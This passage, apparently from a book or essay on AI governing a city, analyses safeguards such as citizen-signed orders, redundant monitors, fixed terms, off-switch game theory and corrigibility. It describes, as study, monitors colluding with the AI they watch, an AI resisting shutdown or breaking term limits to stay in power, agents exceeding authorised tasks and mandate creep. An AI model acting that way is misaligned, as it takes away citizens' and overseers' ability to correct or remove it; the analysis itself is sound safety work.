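Some defenders of handover would build the refusal into the machines. To guard against coups, they suggest an army of AIs loyal to democracy, called *Kemalist AI*, which would refuse to arrest the opposition whether the order came from a president or from a governing AI. The name recalls the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic and several times removed elected governments in its name. The armed AIs would have the same discretion, because a guardian of democracy has to decide when democracy is in danger. If two candidates both claimed to have won an election, the machines would have to choose whom to obey.

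Human soldiers would disagree about such a case, and a coup needs many of them to cooperate. Copies of a single model would probably make the same choice. The few people who trained the model could also make it loyal to someone or something else, so outsiders would have to inspect the training before anyone armed the machines. The proposal's defenders accept that it is itself a handover, and a more final one than relying on soldiers.

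A second idea is to make weapons respond only to orders that enough citizens have signed with private digital keys. No president or committee could then use them alone. But if an order needs the keys of 51 per cent of all voters and only 60 per cent respond, 85 per cent of respondents must agree, which is unlikely to happen in time to stop a missile. A faster version would draw 1,000 citizens at random and require 600 signatures. An order that half the population supported would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing. However, the 1,000 would have to rely on what they were told, and a governing AI might be both their best source of information and very persuasive. The method suits drastic decisions that can be made slowly, such as whether to deploy armed machines against residents.

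Several AIs could check one another, as Rost suggests. If three monitors each miss 10 per cent of breaches, and miss them independently, all three will miss only 1 in 1,000. But if 1 breach in 20 gets past every monitor because they learned from the same data, adding more monitors trained on that data can't reduce the failures below 1 in 20.

Monitors might also cooperate with the AI they are supposed to watch. According to Ball, a recent incident involving the AI company Hugging Face showed that AI agents can exceed their assigned tasks and build on one another's discoveries in ways their operators neither expected nor authorised. Like the bribed group in Weingast's game, a monitor will keep quiet about a breach if it gains more from a share of the proceeds than from reporting it. The city should therefore buy its monitors from rival makers and give them aims that conflict with the governing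 AI's.

Fixed terms have the longest history. The Roman Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency for at most six months, with a mandate to preserve the constitution, not change it. Rost recalls that Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. If the AI's authority ends on a fixed date unless citizens vote to renew it, the limit is as clear as any a constitution could set, and citizens don't have to organise resistance to remove the AI.

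The vote means little if the city can't manage without the AI. Suppose residents would gain 10 million euros a year by putting the council back in charge, but rebuilding the traffic department would cost 100 million. They would renew the AI for another four years, because dismissing it would gain them only 40 million in that time. Keeping a small traffic department running throughout would make their threat to dismiss the AI credible.

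A fixed term may also tempt an AI that wants to stay in power to break its limits. If it knows it will lose next month's vote, it has little left to gain by obeying. Rost points out that the Roman arrangement relied on a dictator who had only a limited advantage over everyone else, lived among people who expected him to step down, and faced consequences if he didn't. The city would do better with an AI that didn't want to stay in power.

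### Why an AI might leave its off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI would let people turn it off. Even an AI that doesn't care about its own survival may resist, because it can't achieve its goal once it is off. The paper considers an AI that tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the AI off.

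Suppose the AI is considering a new road charge. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the charge is worth +10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Switching the AI off is worth 0. If the AI acts at once, it expects

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If the AI defers to a human who always judges correctly, she allows the good charge and stops the bad one, so its expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Her decision gives the AI information it doesn't have, so the AI has an incentive to let her use the switch.

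If she judges wrongly at a rate e, she stops some good charges and allows some bad ones. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e,

which is less than 2 once e exceeds 0.4. More generally, if the AI gives the charge a probability p of being good, and p is above one half, deferring beats acting only when e is below 1 − p. In other words, the human must be wrong less often than the AI would be if it acted alone. An AI that is 99 per cent sure should defer only to someone who errs less than 1 per cent of the time.

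This is a problem for citizens who understand far less than the AI. As the AI learns more about what they want and what its policies will do, it becomes more confident, and the citizens' mistakes become a stronger reason to overrule them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer him an off switch. A superintelligent AI might think of the whole electorate in the same way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the human is only partly rational, the AI will disable its off switch unless it is uncertain.

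Some things count in the citizens' favour. People usually judge important matters better than trivial ones, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a person who allows an action worth U with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718… and β measures how error-prone she is. With β at 5, she judges wrongly 45 per cent of the time when an action is worth +1 or −1, but only 12 per cent of the time when it is worth +10 or −10. Residents may not know whether 3.80 euros is a better charge than 4, but they will notice if they can't reach the hospital. Citizens also know more than the AI about some questions, such as whether they care more about quiet streets or busy shops. An AI might therefore have good reason to defer to them about aims long after it had stopped deferring about methods.

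The game has only one human, but a city has many. Suppose a majority votes to switch off an AI whose road charge would benefit the city as a whole. The majority may have understood the charge perfectly and not wanted to pay it. An AI that maximises the whole city's welfare would still count the vote as a mistake, and would have as much reason to ignore it as if the voters had been confused. So an AI that defers only when deferring improves results doesn't recognise a right to refuse. To respect that right, it would have to obey even when it was sure the voters were wrong.

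### Four routes to an AI that obeys anyway

An AI is *corrigible* if it accepts correction, replacement or shutdown by the people entitled to order it. Rost sees four ways a superintelligent AI might be corrigible.

The AI might value accepting limits as an end in itself. It would then obey them even when doing so led to worse results, as the right to refuse requires. But developers would have to give it this value reliably and check that they had succeeded. Rost regards that as the same problem as the original alignment problem.

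The AI's *design* might make the limits impossible to get round, however clever the AI was. For example, separate hardware might reject any charge above 8 euros. Rost notes that researchers are working on such designs, but that nobody has shown that one would work against a superintelligence.

The AI might be *unable* to break its limits because it isn't capable enough. Rost thinks this contradicts the reason for putting a superintelligence in charge. The contradiction is weaker for a narrow job, because an AI can be very good at forecasting traffic without access to the city's bank accounts.

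Finally, the AI might conclude for itself that it should accept correction, because it governs better when people trust it. Rost leaves open whether this differs from the first route. This route seems less secure, because the AI would have a reason to stop accepting correction once it could govern well without people's trust.

In the Hugging Face incident, agents did things that nobody had authorised, which suggests that it would be unwise to assume developers have already found the first route. We can't tell from one incident how often this happens, or how a model would treat a political mandate, such as a cap that voters have set. A company that found in testing that its new model exceeded its authority could hold the model back, because nobody would depend on it yet. A city would find it much harder to dismiss an AI that already ran its services.

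### How a mandate grows

An AI's mandate could also grow until its original limits meant little. Rost describes three ways this could happen and suggests a different kind of remedy for each. A crisis is the only one of the three in which the AI clearly oversteps its authority first and gets approval later.

| How the mandate grows | What could happen in the city | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary delegation | The road charge works well, so the council gives the AI parking, then buses, then housing | A constitution that is hard to change, for example one that requires two votes with an election in between |
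| Crisis | During a flood the AI takes control of hospitals and food supplies, and the council approves it afterwards | An emergency plan, written in advance, that lists the AI's extra powers and ends them on a fixed date |
| Blurred boundaries | The AI argues that it can't manage traffic without deciding where people build homes | An independent body that rules on where the mandate ends |

Voluntary delegation is the hardest to object to, because elected councillors approve every step for good reasons. It can happen even if the AI doesn't want more power. If the AI does each job better than the council, the case for giving it the next one will always look strong, and the council will end up with little left to decide.

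The remedies have drawbacks. A constitution that stops the council from giving the AI control of housing will sometimes leave people in worse homes. Rost replies that communities may reasonably prefer to govern themselves even when someone else would do it better. An emergency plan can't foresee every emergency, and after a successful rescue there will be pressure to ignore the date when the extra powers end. The independent body must be able to judge the AI's claim that traffic and housing are inseparable. If it can't, it could still rule that housing lies outside the mandate and accept worse traffic.

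### Why people hide things from a ruler that can't bind itself

The AI also becomes worse at finding out what citizens want if they doubt that it will keep to its limits. Economists call one form of this problem the *ratchet effect*. In planned economies, a factory that exceeded its production target often got a higher target the next year, so managers learned to produce less than they could.

Suppose the city wants to reserve the road at rush hour for people who badly need it. A trip is worth 8 euros to half the drivers and 5 euros to the rest, and the AI can't tell them apart. If it charges everyone 6 euros for two years and people trust it to keep that price, the 8-euro drivers pay and the others travel later.

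Now suppose the AI can set a personal charge for each driver in the second year, and wants more money for a clinic. It will charge 8 euros to anyone who paid 6 in the first year, because she has shown how much she needs the road. A driver who values her trip at 8 euros therefore gains 2 in the first year by paying, and nothing in the second. If she stays off the road in the first year, like the 5-euro drivers, the AI will charge her only 5 in the second, and she gains 3. So she stays away in the first year, and the AI learns nothing about who needs the road.

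A different first-year charge doesn't help if drivers care equally about both years. To get the driver who values her trip at 8 euros to pay, the AI would have to charge no more than 5. But the 5-euro drivers would pay that too, so the charge still wouldn't separate the two groups.

This also affects the revelation principle, which assumes that the designer, here the AI, keeps its word. Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz showed in 2001 that when the designer can't fully commit and deals with a single person, it is still enough to ask her for her type, and honesty can still be one of her best answers. But the best available mechanism may need her to lie some of the time. The lies protect her because the AI has less reason to act on an answer that may be false. Making the AI better at detecting lies could therefore leave both sides worse off.

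Another solution is to stop the AI from learning things that it could misuse. Suppose the city wants to know how many residents evade the road charge. Each resident tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 58 per cent of 10,000 residents say "yes", about 16 per cent of them evade the charge, but no single "yes" proves that the resident who said it is an evader. The method needs no promise from the AI, but it provides only totals. To compensate each shopkeeper for his losses, the AI would have to know what he lost, and he would have to trust it not to misuse that information.
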